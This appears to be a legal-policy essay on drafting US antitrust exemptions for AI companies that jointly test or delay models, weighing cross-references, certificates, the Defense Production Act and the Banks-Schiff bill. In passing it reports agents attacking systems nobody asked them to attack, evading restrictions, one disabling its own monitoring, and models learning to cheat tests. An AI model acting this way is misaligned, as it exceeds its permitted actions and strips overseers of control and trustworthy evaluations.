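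A law that uses a cross-reference takes part of its meaning from another document. For example, a statute could read, "The antitrust laws shall not apply to an agreement to delay an AI model until it passes the biological weapons tests that NIST publishes." Lawyers for two companies making such an agreement could look up the tests, and the companies would not need anyone's permission. But if NIST replaced the tests in 2029, the lawyers would have to know whether the exemption referred to the old tests or the new ones.

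The Supreme Court dealt with a similar question in *Jam v. International Finance Corp.* (2019). The corporation, the World Bank's arm for lending to private business, had lent $450 million for a coal-fired power plant in Gujarat, India. Budha Ismail Jam and other local people sued it in Washington, alleging that the plant had polluted their air, land and water. A 1945 act gave international organisations the "same immunity" from lawsuits as foreign governments. That immunity was almost complete in 1945, but since 1976 people have been able to sue foreign governments over many commercial activities. The corporation claimed the immunity that foreign governments had in 1945.

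It lost by seven votes to one. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Canon Aimed at International Organization Immunity* (2018) records that the Court linked the two kinds of immunity so that "the one develops in tandem with the other". The Court relied partly on a presumption called the reference canon. When a statute refers to a general subject, judges presume that it means the law on that subject when the question arises. When it cites a particular statute by title or section number, they presume that it means the text as it stood when Congress made the reference.

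This is consistent with *New Prime*, where the Court gave "contracts of employment" its 1925 meaning. The 1945 act also kept its original meaning, but that meaning was to follow another body of law, which had changed.

By the same reasoning, "the tests that NIST publishes" would probably follow NIST's revisions, and "the tests in NIST's guide of October 2026" would probably stay fixed. *Jam* concerned a body of law, so a judge might treat an agency's guidance differently. Congress can remove the doubt by adding "as in effect on 1 January 2027" or "as revised from time to time". The first phrase could leave A and B with an old test that newer models have learned to cheat, while the second would allow NIST to change what the companies may lawfully do by editing a web page.

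A certification clause requires an official to review the agreement itself: "The antitrust laws shall not apply to an agreement while a certificate from the Secretary of Commerce is in force, stating that the agreement is necessary to reduce a serious risk from AI." Congress has made a similar exemption for small businesses in the U.S. Code's *Title 15, Commerce and Trade*, under which the antitrust laws do not apply to conduct that the President requests under an approved voluntary programme and finds to be "in the public interest as contributing to the national defense". An official who reads the agreement can see who is taking part and how long the delay will last, which a published test can't show.

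The third technique is a rulemaking power with limits set in the act: "The Secretary may by rule exempt kinds of agreement to test AI models, or to delay their release, in order to prevent mass casualties. No rule may exempt an agreement on prices, customers or political opinions." The secretary would normally have to publish a draft, consider comments and explain the final version, and would have to repeat these steps to change the rule. *42 USC 6272* has worked roughly this way since 1975 for agreements about international energy emergencies. Companies can get antitrust immunity for such agreements only under standards and procedures that the energy secretary sets with the Attorney General's approval.

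Judges also expect an agency to explain a change of policy. In 2020 the Supreme Court stopped the Department of Homeland Security from ending a programme for immigrants who had arrived as children, partly because the department had not considered how much people relied on it. The department could have tried again with better reasons, so the duty to explain slows a change without preventing it. The limits in the act are stronger protection, because under the sample clause no secretary could exempt a joint filter on political claims, even with good reasons.

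### A bill to put the institute into law

All three techniques depend on an agency that will continue to exist and do the work. The US institute is the natural candidate, but it still has no statute of its own. On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 for Jay Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act, which would give the institute one.

The bill would create a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" within NIST. Earlier that month, the discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which Obernolte wrote with Lori Trahan, had called it the "Center for AI Standards and Innovation". The text before the House Science Committee, its *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), has "Security" in the main provision but "Standards" in the new entry for the table of contents.

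The center would measure risks from AI systems, help companies and agencies exchange information about reducing them, and support American leadership in AI. Its director would make voluntary agreements with developers to test models for cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Staff would also work on defenses against jailbreaks, tampering and the copying of models, and compare American systems with those of foreign adversaries. Most of these duties resemble those Howard Lutnick listed in 2025. The bill leaves out his instruction to oppose foreign regulation, and expressly lets the director work with similar institutes abroad, except in adversary countries.

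The committee added work on standards for AI agents, on explaining how models reach their answers, and on AI that does AI research by itself. These additions bring the bill closer to covering loss of control over AI, which the substitute does not mention. Representative Valerie Foushee, a Democratic sponsor, withdrew an amendment on child safety assessments.

The substitute never uses the word "safety", even for the biological weapons tests that Congress would fund under it. According to Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space, and Technology Committee*, a similar 2024 bill had the stated purpose of leadership in evaluating the "robustness, resilience, and safety" of AI systems. The official title of the U.S. Congress' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) mentions only the evaluation of AI systems.

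The bill also leaves one of its main definitions to officials. The director and other officials would have 180 days after enactment to publish a definition of "covered artificial intelligence system", the subject of much of the center's work. The definition would identify the characteristics and capabilities of systems with "national or economic security implications", and the director could update it whenever he thought it appropriate. This is sensible for an office deciding which models to test, but if an antitrust exemption borrowed the term, each update would change which agreements were lawful. "Economic security" is also broad enough to include a model that threatens an American company's market share.

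The bill would work best with a cross-reference, because the center would help NIST write standards and could publish its evaluations. The bill gives the director no power to make or enforce rules, so Congress would have to grant any rulemaking or certification power separately, perhaps to the commerce secretary. The center would not have to publish its evaluations, so a director could lawfully repeat the 2026 halt.

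The center could also be short of money. The bill authorises $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, and Congress had appropriated up to $10 million for 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte called his own bill's figure "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it until the bill was ready for the House floor. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, said in his *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* that the center might need more than the amendments proposed. The bill would only authorise the spending, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year.

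The section of the bill on the center would expire five years after enactment, so an exemption that relied on the center's tests could outlast that section. The bill may not become law. In mid-November, AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a page in a tracker of science legislation, listed no action after the committee's vote. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and if the bill has not passed by then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

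### An exemption for "the AI Safety Institute"

Suppose that in December 2024 Congress had exempted agreements "to carry out the biological weapons tests that the AI Safety Institute publishes". Six months later, no federal body had that name. A judge would probably accept that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation was the same institute, because Lutnick renamed an existing office, which kept its agreements with developers. The Office of Congresswoman Foushee (2026) describes the center in the bill as "previously named the U.S. AI Safety Institute", which suggests that at least one sponsor considers them the same body.

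The bill would require the commerce secretary to "establish" a center, but it doesn't identify the center as the existing institute under a new name. If the bill passed, customers suing A and B could argue that Congress had created a new body and that the exemption had lapsed with the old one. They might well lose, but A's lawyers would have to warn the company about the argument before it signed anything.

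Congress could prevent the dispute with a successor clause in the exemption: "'Institute' means the office within NIST that carries out evaluations of AI models on the date of enactment, under whatever name, and any federal body that takes over those evaluations." If the exemption lacked one, a later Congress could add a deeming provision to the act that renamed the institute. Such a provision requires courts to treat one thing as another, for example, "A reference in any law to the AI Safety Institute shall count as a reference to the Center for AI Security and Innovation." Congress did this for the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in 2018. Obernolte's bill contains neither clause.

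Both clauses still work if the institute is renamed, but neither helps if its work changes. The institute might keep its name, stop testing whether models could help make biological weapons, and publish only rankings of models' ability in mathematics and coding. An exemption for "the tests that the Institute publishes" would then protect A and B if they delayed their models until both were good at mathematics, but not if they delayed them because they were worried about a pathogen.

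Even a clause referring to whoever "takes over those evaluations" might not identify a single body. In June 2026 Trump gave the National Security Agency part of the government's work on frontier models, and the agency's tests are classified. A and B could find that the exemption referred to two agencies, one with a public test and one with a test they were not allowed to discuss. The drafter should name the task as well as the agency, for instance "tests of whether a model helps people make biological weapons".

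### How the Defense Production Act does it

The Defense Production Act combines a certificate with rulemaking, and Congress has amended the meaning of its central term several times. The antitrust defense in its section on voluntary agreements also covers claims under similar state laws. The procedure is demanding, as the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* sets out. If A and B wanted to use it for their bioweapons test, it would work roughly as follows:

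1. The President, or a Senate-confirmed official acting for him, finds a possible "direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs" and consults the companies.
2. The companies draft the agreement at meetings with the official, the Attorney General and the FTC's chairman, or their delegates. The public may usually attend, and someone must make a verbatim transcript.
3. The official certifies in writing that the agreement is necessary. The Attorney General must also find that no agreement less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve the purpose, and must publish the finding.
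4. The agreement lasts five years, with a possible renewal, and a federal employee attends the meetings at which the companies carry it out.

If customers sued, A and B would have to prove that they had kept to the agreement's terms and that the government had actively supervised it. They would lose the defense if the customers showed that A and B had acted in order to violate the antitrust laws.

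The official or the Attorney General may also end or change the agreement at any time. The companies keep their protection for what they have already done but immediately lose it for anything they do later. This works tolerably well for companies sharing out medical supplies. A committee in a 2020 draft agreement would have done that during the pandemic, according to the Congressional Research Service. But if the agreement ended after A and B had kept their models off the market for four months, they would have lost four months of sales and would have to stop cooperating before the test was complete.

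The definition of "national defense", the subject of these agreements, has expanded a great deal since 1950. In testimony to Congress, Levin (2025) quotes the original definition, which covered the armed forces, the Atomic Energy Commission, other agencies concerned with defense, and military aid to allies. Congress added emergency preparedness in 1994, the protection of critical infrastructure in 2003 and homeland security in 2009. The current definition, quoted in the Virginia Department of Emergency Management's *Overview and Application of the Defense Production Act*, also includes energy production, stockpiling and space.

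Presidents have interpreted the widened law broadly. In 2022, after a contamination scare closed a factory in Michigan, President Biden used another part of the act to give priority to ingredients for infant formula. His determination, in the U.S. Code (2023), described the supply chain as critical infrastructure "essential to the national defense". A bill that a House committee approved by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026 would expand the definition of national defense again to emphasise public health, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*.

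The act has remained useful for more than seventy years because Congress allowed its purpose to change, which is a fair argument for flexibility. But Congress made the main changes itself by amending the statute, and it mostly added subjects. Adding homeland security did not take protection away from companies that already had an approved agreement about military production. Official lists of AI safety work have both gained and lost subjects, and a loss is much worse for a company that has already signed an agreement. The public has reason to worry about additions instead, because each subject added to "national defense" lets officials approve more cooperation between rivals, at customers' expense.

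Most of the act expires unless Congress renews it, which Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, says has happened at least 53 times. Those parts lapsed in October 2025, and Congress revived them in November. The section on voluntary agreements does not expire with the rest, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025), but the section that defines "national defense" does. For several weeks, the antitrust defense therefore apparently remained in force without the definition of its main term. Congress could avoid this problem in an AI exemption by giving the definition and the exemption the same expiry date.

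### Flexibility or reliance?

The best argument for letting an agency define "AI safety" is that officials' knowledge of AI changes quickly, as British views of loss of control did between 2023 and 2026. American agencies published guidance on uncontrolled agents in October 2026, before Congress had passed any law on the subject. An agency can probably also correct a wrong definition before it does much harm.

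There is also a democratic argument for letting an agency define the term. The Congress of 2027 has no better claim than the Congress of 2035 to decide what counts as dangerous. Changing an act takes both houses and usually the president, and in practice most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so an old definition can survive long after most members want to replace it. Voters choose the president, who chooses the commerce secretary, so letting the secretary update the definition gives a new majority some influence over it without a new act.

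This second argument is weaker than it looks. A later majority can amend a fixed definition, but its members have to vote on the new wording. A secretary can revise a web page without a vote in Congress, and few people will have chosen a president for his views on testing AI models.

The public also benefits when the companies can rely on their protection. If A and B expect the next secretary to withdraw it, they won't sign, and the public will lose the benefit of the agreement.

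The argument that knowledge changes is sound, but it applies mainly to methods. A good test of whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen may be obsolete in a year, but the reason for running it will be the same. Congress can reasonably specify the harm in law and let the agency update the test. This division works less well for dangers nobody has thought of, so the agency needs some power to add harms to the list.

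The main objection to certificates is that they allow favoritism. A secretary could approve a test that two larger companies' models pass and a smaller rival's model fails, or delay a certificate for a company that had criticized the president. The reported removal of a director with ties to Anthropic and the institute's reported informal link to the White House would give a company on bad terms with the administration reason to worry, though they don't show that an official would misuse a certificate.

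Requiring several agencies to agree may help less than it used to. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the expertise and independence of federal agencies. It cites *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, the latter of which concerns the president's power to remove agency heads. It proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to AI companies, so no developer could choose its own. This would make it harder to rig A and B's test, but someone would still have to decide whether the two companies could lawfully wait for the result.

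### Matching safeguards to objections

Each safeguard in the table answers a particular objection, and most have a cost.

| Objection | Safeguard | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| The agency gets a new name | A successor clause | The agency may also change its work |
| The agency drops the test or stops publishing it | The act names the task, and the last published test applies until a new one replaces it | The old test may be too easy |
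| A new secretary withdraws protection | Changes apply only to later agreements, and existing ones run for a fixed term | A bad certificate also lasts for its full term |
| Officials stretch the exemption to new subjects | The act lists the harms and excludes prices, customers and opinions | A new danger may fall outside the list |
| The list becomes outdated | The agency may add a danger by rule if it could cause the same number of deaths | Rulemaking can take a year or more |
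| An official favours certain companies | Published criteria, written reasons, a deadline, equal access and review by a court | An official can still choose criteria that suit a friend |

The Defense Production Act already has several of these safeguards. It requires written findings, and participating companies must be "reasonably representative" of their industry, which would make it difficult to approve a private arrangement between two favoured developers. Its most serious weakness for A and B is that it does not protect an agreement from early termination. Congress could correct this by letting officials end an agreement early only if the companies broke its terms or obtained approval by giving false information.

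A fixed term would protect A and B from a new secretary, but it would also protect them if the test turned out to be useless and they still kept their models off the market. A short term would limit that harm. Five years is reasonable for an agreement to share test results but much too long for a promise to delay a product. That promise could last six months, with one renewal if the test is still incomplete.

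## The antitrust exemption proposals of 2026, and a test of three definitions

In July 2026, two months before Dario Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver, a Republican and a Democratic senator proposed an exemption that would cover delays like A and B's. The exemption relies on a list of dangers instead of the phrase "AI safety". Companies would have to notify the Justice Department but would not need its approval.

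### The Banks and Schiff bill

Under the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which Jim Banks of Indiana and Adam Schiff of California introduced on 23 July, two kinds of cooperation would not count as antitrust violations. Companies could exchange information or assistance relating to a "covered artificial intelligence security risk". They could also agree to delay or limit the release, use, training or development of AI in order to reduce such a risk. The bill defines the risk as the potential for at least one of the following:

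- an adversary country steals, copies, develops or uses AI in a way that significantly threatens national security
- AI substantially helps someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon
- AI disrupts critical infrastructure, with a likely significant impact on security or on public health or safety
- AI substantially reduces people's ability to monitor, control or shut it down
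- AI improves its own capabilities, or those of other AI, and so creates a substantial risk of one of the results above
- AI is vulnerable to unauthorised access that would create such a risk or benefit an adversary country

The adversary countries are the "covered nations" in an existing defense statute: China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

The sponsors used the word "security" to define the scope and put "threats" in the title. They used "safety" only once, in a phrase about public health, to describe what damaged infrastructure could endanger. But the list includes loss of control, which several definitions of AI security leave out, and a judge would follow the list over those definitions.

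This list covers A and B's bioweapons test, their test for models that escape restrictions, and their 90-day delay to protect hospitals from a criminal gang. The delay is covered because the sponsors, unlike the legislatures of California and New York, did not make coverage depend on how closely a human supervises a cyberattack. The bill has no threshold of deaths or dollars, and it refers to a "potential" for harm, so A and B would not have to show that a disaster had been likely.

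Little in the bill depends on official vocabulary. The sponsors took their definition of artificial intelligence from a 2019 defense act, which President Trump's order on "Super Intelligence" could not change. They also left the US institute out of the text, so its renaming requires no correction to the bill. The press release, the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), mentions "NIST's CAISI" as a body through which companies might coordinate, and that name was out of date within three months.

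The protection is weaker than the word "exemption" suggests. The Office of Senator Adam Schiff uses that word in its press release, but its one-page summary, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), more accurately describes the bill as an "affirmative defense". If customers sued, A and B would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a listed risk, though the bill allows an "insubstantial part" of their conduct to have other purposes. If B's model was running late for ordinary reasons, the customers would ask for every email in which a manager welcomed the delay, and the case might last for years.

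Before a joint delay, A and B would have to send the Justice Department's antitrust chief a written notice describing the risk and the planned restriction. They could then begin immediately. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop them if they failed to prove their purpose, or if the government showed that the delay was reasonably likely to increase the listed risks overall. This is much better for A and B than a certificate that a new secretary could withdraw, because the Attorney General would have to convince a judge.

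But the department would have to keep the notice secret, so A's customers might wait months for a product without learning why. The department has good reason to withhold an explanation of how a model could help someone make a pathogen, but it could safely publish the length of the delay. The bill also sets no maximum length, so a delay could last for years as long as the companies could still prove their purpose.

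The sponsors presented the bill mainly as a response to Chinese copying. The press release from Senator Jim Banks' office, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), describes it as a way to combat "Chinese espionage". Schiff's summary focuses on distillation, or training a model on another model's answers. It reports that Anthropic caught Chinese laboratories using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. The summary lists sharing information and assistance under "What Companies Can Do" but omits delays, which the press release describes. A senator who read only the summary could therefore miss the delays, the part of the bill that matters most to A and B.

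Encode AI, an advocacy group, mentioned "a serious loss of control" in its endorsement of the bill. Google also endorsed the bill, as did the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development.

Senators also tried a faster route, the annual defense policy bill. Congress passes that bill nearly every year, so members often attach proposals that might fail alone. Gold reports that the senators had secured a narrow exemption in the bill earlier in 2026, but also describes them as having "sought" it, which suggests that it did not survive the negotiations. It is unclear how closely the clause followed the Banks and Schiff text.

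### What the companies asked for

The request that drew the most attention came from Anthropic's chief executive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had started to accelerate its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". He acknowledged that some of this would be "legally challenging" and would need the government's support.

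The waiver Amodei requested was much narrower than his plan. He asked the government either to mediate between the companies or to issue a waiver for some "safety conversations", according to *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026). Such a waiver would let A and B discuss their bioweapons test, but it would not clearly protect a promise to hold back a model. The Banks and Schiff bill would cover much more of Amodei's plan because it would protect agreements to limit training and development.

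In an earlier essay quoted in Lawfare, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers "also did so in a verifiable manner". If rivals accept a conditional offer like this, a court could well find an agreement under section 1 of the Sherman Act.

OpenAI's Sam Altman thought the companies could begin without an exemption. Mills reports that on 21 September OpenAI also called for international technical standards under US leadership. These positions are consistent, because much safety work is probably lawful already and companies that each follow a government standard do not need to make promises to one another. But Altman's answer does not help A and B if no government standard exists and neither will wait unless the other does.

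By November Amodei was putting more weight on legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and outside evaluators inside each company, and would set "speed limits" on AI that improves itself. If Congress imposed such limits, A and B would have less need for an exemption.

There is some evidence that legal doubt already restricts cooperation. The International Center for Law & Economics notes that OpenAI and Anthropic limited their joint evaluation in 2025 to models they had already released, and it relays a suggestion that antitrust concerns may constrain joint work on unreleased models. A and B would most want to test unreleased models, because a warning is more useful before release. But antitrust may not have been the reason for the limit, since a company also has commercial grounds for keeping an unfinished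 product from its closest competitor.

Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, argue that the Banks and Schiff bill would keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security. Schnabel leads the Law Reform Institute, which endorsed the bill. An earlier article in Lawfare proposed modelling new protection on the exemption for sharing information about cyber threats, and the sponsors describe their bill in similar terms. CEI, a free-market research group, instead asked the enforcement agencies for guidance on AI safety and security collaboration.

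### The case against an exemption

The Trump administration was unsympathetic. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. A moat, in business slang, is anything that protects an established company from competitors. Amodei called his waiver "narrow" and Law360 called the exemption "broad", but these adjectives give a judge little guidance, because an exemption can cover a single subject, such as slowing development, and still affect every customer in the industry.

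Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself. Karpf notes that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing down. If every leading company slowed by the same amount, Anthropic would keep its lead.

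Mills quotes Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, making a related complaint that the proposals would let "market-dominant" laboratories "define the rules and safety standards" for everyone.

Gomez's objection is stronger against common standards than against delays. If A and B hold back their models for six months, a smaller company that has made no promise gains six months to catch up, and would probably welcome the delay. But if A and B write a test that suits their own models, and large customers refuse to buy anything that hasn't passed it, the smaller company may lose sales even though its product is safe. The Banks and Schiff bill does not require A and B to consult smaller rivals or to let them join. Congress could require A and B to give those rivals a fair chance to comment on any common test, which would be only a small burden.

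Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse". They do not oppose safety talks and suggest how to structure them until Washington has what they consider real leadership. Their suspicion about motives may be right for some executives and wrong for others. Congress has no way of knowing which, but it can require each company to prove its purpose for each agreement, as Banks and Schiff propose.

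Most of the antitrust specialists surveyed by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce also opposed an exemption, but they disagreed about the alternative. One wanted the government to regulate frontier models because the major developers had shown they would not remove the risks themselves. Another thought a standards organisation could deal with safety under existing law. At least one would accept either an exemption or guidance for explicit coordination, and feared a "slippery slope" without it. The specialists who trust existing law, like Evan Miller, are persuasive about tests and incident reports but less helpful to A and B on the delay.

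### The accord at the White House

On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence". *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that technology executives signed a separate accord the same day, after a White House summit. Amodei calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and writes in his November essay that it "advocated" industry-wide steps similar to those Anthropic had taken with outside evaluators, to whom Anthropic gives the kind of access that employees have.

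If A and B each let evaluators in, they run little antitrust risk, because their customers can still buy the same products on the same dates. The evaluators could also make a later agreement easier to enforce, because they could tell A whether B had kept its promise without revealing B's trade secrets.

An accord cannot exempt anyone from antitrust law, even if a president supports it. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies had bought up surplus gasoline to raise prices, and they argued that federal officials had known of the programme and approved. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity, because Congress had specified how companies could obtain it and they had not followed the procedure. A and B would likewise have no defense if they promised the president that they would delay their models.

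### Three sample clauses and six agreements

The three clauses below are illustrations and do not come from any bill. They differ in how they describe the purpose of a protected agreement.

- Safety clause: "The antitrust laws shall not apply to an agreement to promote AI safety."
- Harms clause: "The antitrust laws shall not apply to an agreement to find out whether an AI model could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people through a weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control, or to prevent it from doing so."
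- Certificate clause: "The antitrust laws shall not apply to an agreement while the office within NIST that evaluates AI models certifies that it reduces a risk from AI."

The US institute does not have the power to issue certificates, so Congress would have to grant it. The certificate clause identifies the institute by its work so that the clause would still apply if the institute were renamed.

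Suppose that A and B want to make six agreements:

1. They share the results of their bioweapons tests, including tests on unreleased models.
2. Each tells the other within three days when one of its agents gets around a restriction.
3. Neither releases its new model until both models pass the bioweapons test.
4. Both install the same filter to stop chatbots from holding romantic conversations with children.
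5. Neither lets its models repeat any political claim on a joint list of misinformation.
6. Neither sells access to its best model for less than $100 a month, because, they explain, a low price puts a dangerous product in too many hands.

For the safety clause, the table's dates are possible enactment dates, because a court normally gives an undefined phrase the meaning it had when Congress passed the act. "Yes" means US officials then treated the danger as a matter of AI safety. "Arguable" means they recognised the danger but used another name for it, or the official texts conflicted. "Unlikely" means they had left the danger out or rejected the concern. For the certificate clause, the dates are when A and B apply for a certificate, and the entries estimate their chances of getting one.

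| Agreement | Safety clause | Harms clause | Certificate clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing biological test results | 2023: yes; 2025 and late 2026: arguable | Yes | Likely at all three dates |
| Reporting agent incidents | 2023: yes; 2025: unlikely; late 2026: arguable | Only for potentially deadly behaviour | 2023: likely; 2025: possible; late 2026: likely |
| Delaying releases | 2023: yes; 2025 and late 2026: arguable | Yes | 2023: possible; 2025 and late 2026: unlikely |
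| Child-protection filter | 2023: arguable; 2025 and late 2026: yes | No | Possible at all three dates |
| Rule on political misinformation | 2023: arguable; 2025 and late 2026: unlikely | No | 2023: possible; 2025 and late 2026: unlikely |
| Price floor | Unlikely at all three dates | Unlikely | Unlikely at all three dates |

A "no" means that the exemption would not apply and a court would judge the agreement under ordinary antitrust law, which might still permit it.

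The table also exaggerates the effect of official usage, because a judge interpreting "AI safety" would hear other evidence, such as how researchers used the phrase. But an "arguable" exemption offers little protection against triple damages.

### Why some results change

The safety clause covers either both sharing test results and delaying releases or neither, because both concern the same danger. By the end of 2025, US officials had reclassified that danger from "safety" to national security. Losing the exemption would matter much more for the delay, since A and B could probably share results lawfully without it.

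The result is least stable for incident reports, because loss of control was in Biden's order, missing from Howard Lutnick's June 2025 list, and back in agency guidance by October 2026. If Congress had passed the safety clause in 2025, A and B could have remained tied to that year's narrow official usage even after the government changed its position.

The safety clause becomes more useful for the child-protection filter over time. In 2023, the British definition covered the harm this filter targets, but Biden's principles did not mention children. Trump's order of December 2025 explicitly applied the word "safety" to them. An exemption for "AI safety" written that month might therefore have protected a chatbot filter more clearly than a test for biological weapons, which its campaigners probably would not have expected.

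The harms clause excludes the filter at every date. That is a real drawback for parents, but Congress could add harm to children to the list. It would also have to consider the threshold, since a chatbot usually harms one child at a time. The filter would also have a reasonable chance of being lawful under ordinary antitrust law, because A and B would still compete on price, quality and nearly everything else.

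The rule on political misinformation arguably counted as a safety measure in 2023, because British ministers treated misinformation as a safety matter and Biden's order included harmful outputs in safety testing. After January 2025, US officials were more likely to see such a rule as the problem. The rule would not qualify under the harms clause, regardless of who was president.

The entries for the certificate clause are guesses about what officials would do. Weapons appear on every version of the institute's task list, so approval for test results is fairly likely. A joint delay would probably have had its best chance of approval in 2023, though Biden's order also committed the government to stopping collusion. Lutnick wanted fewer limits on innovators, and an administration that accuses companies of "moat-digging" is unlikely to approve a joint delay. Trump had become more open to guardrails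 by November 2026, so this estimate could be wrong within months.

The wording of the harms clause does not plainly rule out an exemption for the price floor, since someone could argue that a high price prevents deaths by keeping a model away from amateurs. A judge would probably still reject that argument, and the price floor would fail under all three definitions, because courts read exemptions narrowly and treat price fixing as the standard example of an illegal agreement. Excluding price agreements by name would be safer, whichever of the three clauses Congress chose.

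### The Senate bill and the same six agreements

The Banks and Schiff bill resembles the harms clause but covers more. It would protect the exchange of test results. It would also protect more incident reports, because a substantial loss of control qualifies even without a risk of death. A report about an agent that disabled its own monitoring while booking a restaurant might therefore qualify. The delay would qualify once A and B had given notice. The child-protection filter would not, since nothing on the list concerns harm to individual users.

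Most rules on political misinformation would also fall outside the bill, with one possible exception. The list includes an adversary country's use of AI in a way that significantly threatens national security. If A and B agreed that their models would not repeat claims from a Chinese influence campaign, they could argue that they were limiting the "use" of AI to reduce that risk. The argument would be strongest if the campaign itself relied on AI, and much weaker if many Americans also believed the claims. A and B would also have to prove that they had no other purpose.

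The bill has an odd gap on price fixing. Schiff's summary lists price fixing as still illegal, but the bill's exclusion of it covers only the exchange of information and assistance, not agreements that delay or "otherwise" limit the use of AI. A price floor limits use, since fewer people will pay $100 than $20. A and B would still have to prove that they set the price exclusively to reduce a listed risk, and they would very probably fail.

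The sponsors may have drafted it this way because the same sentence also excludes boycotts, and customers could describe a joint refusal to release a model as a boycott. If the exclusion covered delays, it might cancel the protection that A and B need. Congress could close the gap with a separate sentence: "No agreement to delay or limit artificial intelligence may fix prices or divide customers."
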